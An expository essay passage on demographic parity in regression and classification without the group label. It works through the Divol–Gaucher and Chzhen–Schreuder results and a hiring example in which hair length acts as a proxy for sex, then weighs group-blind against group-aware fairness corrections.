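In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher prove that any group-blind rule that achieves parity must depart from the raw scores' ranking within at least one group, by reversing the order of two people or giving them the same score. They assume that the raw scores don't already satisfy parity and that every set of features could belong to a member of either group.

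To see why, suppose a rule kept the order in both groups. Within each group, each adjusted score would then come from exactly one raw score. The same file can belong to a man or a woman, and it gets the same raw score and the same adjusted score either way, so each adjusted score must correspond to the same raw score in both groups. Since the adjusted scores have the same distribution in both groups, the raw scores must too, so there was no gap to correct.

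Divol and Gaucher also describe the most accurate group-blind rule. Suppose a population has equal numbers of women and men, and 100 women and 90 men share the same features. A group-blind rule must give them all the same score, so 90 women and 90 men cancel out when we compare the groups, and only the surplus of 10 women affects parity. But changing that score affects all 190 people. If 100 women and 10 men share the features, the surplus is 90 and a change affects only 110 people. For the same effect on parity, the rule therefore loses less accuracy by changing the scores of people whose features strongly indicate their group.

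Formally, the cost of moving a person with features $x$ and raw score $\eta(x)$ to a new score $y$ is

$$\frac{(\eta(x)-y)^2}{|\Delta(x)|}, \qquad \Delta(x) \propto \frac{P(\text{group 1} \mid x)}{p_1} - \frac{P(\text{group 2} \mid x)}{p_2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the groups' shares of the population. The best rule uses only a person's raw score and $\Delta$, which measures how strongly their features suggest one group or the other. People whose features are equally common in both groups keep their raw scores.

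Unlike group-aware transport, this rule generally has no simple formula. When the label is used, applying a cut-off to the fair score gives the most accurate fair decision at every level. This can fail without the label, because the best fair decisions at different cut-offs can be inconsistent, so that a strict rule accepts someone whom a more lenient rule rejects.

*An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) had earlier given an explicit rule that doesn't use the group label. It treats everyone whose features are more common in group 1 as a member of group 1, and likewise for group 2. It then ranks people within the surplus on their side (the excess of that group's share over the other's at each set of features) and gives the same score to people with equal ranks on the two sides. One version also makes the average squared change equal in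 the two groups.

Chzhen and Schreuder consider their own rule unsuitable for real use because it will treat a member of a minority who "looks like" a member of the majority as part of the majority. That person may be harmed by a correction that was meant to help. They propose letting the rule use the group label.

### A short-haired applicant

An example shows what such an applicant can lose. Suppose an employer scores 100 women and 100 men on experience alone. The files also record hair length, which is irrelevant to the job.

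| Hair and raw score | Women | Men | Group-blind parity | Group-aware transport, women | Group-aware transport, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 40 | 40 | 10 | 45 | 43.75 | 40 |
| Long, 50 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 53 | 47 |
| Short, 50 | 10 | 40 | 45 | 53 | 47 |
| Short, 60 | 10 | 40 | 55 | 60 | 56.25 |

The last two columns are averages, because group-aware transport splits people with tied scores at random. In the group-blind column, women outnumber men by 30 at each score among people with long hair, and men outnumber women by 30 at each score among people with short hair. The rule matches 40 with 50 and 50 with 60, and gives each pair its average. Half of the women and half of the men get 45, and the rest get 55, so parity holds exactly. With numbers this simple, Chzhen and Schreuder's rule is the same as the most accurate group-blind rule.

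A short-haired woman with a raw score of 50 drops to 45, although women are the lower-scoring group. With long hair and the same experience, she would get 55. Group-aware transport would give her 53 on average and never less than 50. The ten women with a raw score of 60 lose 5 points and end up at 55, the same as long-haired women with a raw score of 50, while all 20 long-haired men gain 5 points.

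The group-blind rule also changes scores more than group-aware transport does, with a mean squared change of 25 rather than 15. If the employer had not recorded hair length, the best group-blind rule would have had to give everyone a score of 50, with a mean squared change of 50. Recording this irrelevant feature halves the mean squared change because hair length helps predict who is a woman. Lipton and colleagues warn of this incentive to collect features that predict the group but not the outcome.

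The employer might instead guess each applicant's sex from hair length and apply the ordinary transport maps. In this example, the guess is right for 80% of applicants, but the average gap falls only from 6 points to 1.95. The maps would close the gap if every applicant received the one for their own group, but a fifth of them receive the other group's map.

Generali Lince and colleagues also found that this shortcut generally fails to achieve parity. Their group-blind method estimates $\Delta$ for each person and solves the transport problem with the cost above. On the law school and crime data, it came close to the trade-off between accuracy and parity of group-aware transport. Avoiding the label may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly in some datasets. But Divol and Gaucher's result still applies to this method, so it can't preserve the order within groups.

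Simple models can make the problem worse. Chzhen and Schreuder consider two groups with normally distributed features, where one group has twice the variance of the other. Any weighted sum of the features then also has twice the variance in that group, so the only linear group-blind rule that satisfies parity gives everyone the same score.

### An open gap or a hidden one

Under group-blind parity, two people with identical files always get the same result, and nobody has to state their race to apply. Applicants also can't gain by misreporting their group, which the 1989 committee feared they might do under within-group scoring. For someone who thinks classifying individuals by race is wrong in itself, these advantages may outweigh a good deal of inaccuracy.

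But group-blind parity also treats equal scores differently, so it doesn't satisfy people who object to transport for that reason. In the hair-length example, two people with a raw score of 50 end up 10 points apart because of their hair. The gap is smaller under group-aware transport, where a woman and a man with a raw score of 50 end up 6 points apart on average because of their sex. A critic who wants equal scores to be treated equally should reject both rules.

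Supporters of parity also have reason to dislike the group-blind rule. Parity is usually meant to help a disadvantaged group, but this rule lowers the scores of members who don't resemble the rest of the group. These may be the people who overcame the most to get where they are, such as a woman in a field with few women.

Group-aware transport is also easier to inspect. An organisation can publish two cut-offs, so that anyone can see how much advantage each group receives and debate whether it is too much. A group-blind model's effect on an applicant may depend on dozens of features that nobody chose as signs of group membership. The employment offices did keep their group-aware scoring secret, but this was due to a reporting policy that they could have changed.

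Where the law allows use of the group label, then, someone who has decided on parity should use it openly. Where the law forbids it, a group-blind model is not clearly safe. Lipton and colleagues point out that if the other features fully reveal the label, a rule can reproduce any group-aware treatment without taking the label as an input, and they argue that such a rule should be no less legally suspect than one that uses the label. An employer who can't use the label would do better to look for a more accurate test with a smaller gap. If selection errors fall more heavily on able members of the lower-scoring group, as the committee argued, a more accurate test reduces those errors without giving anyone points for race or for traits, such as hair, that can reveal group membership.
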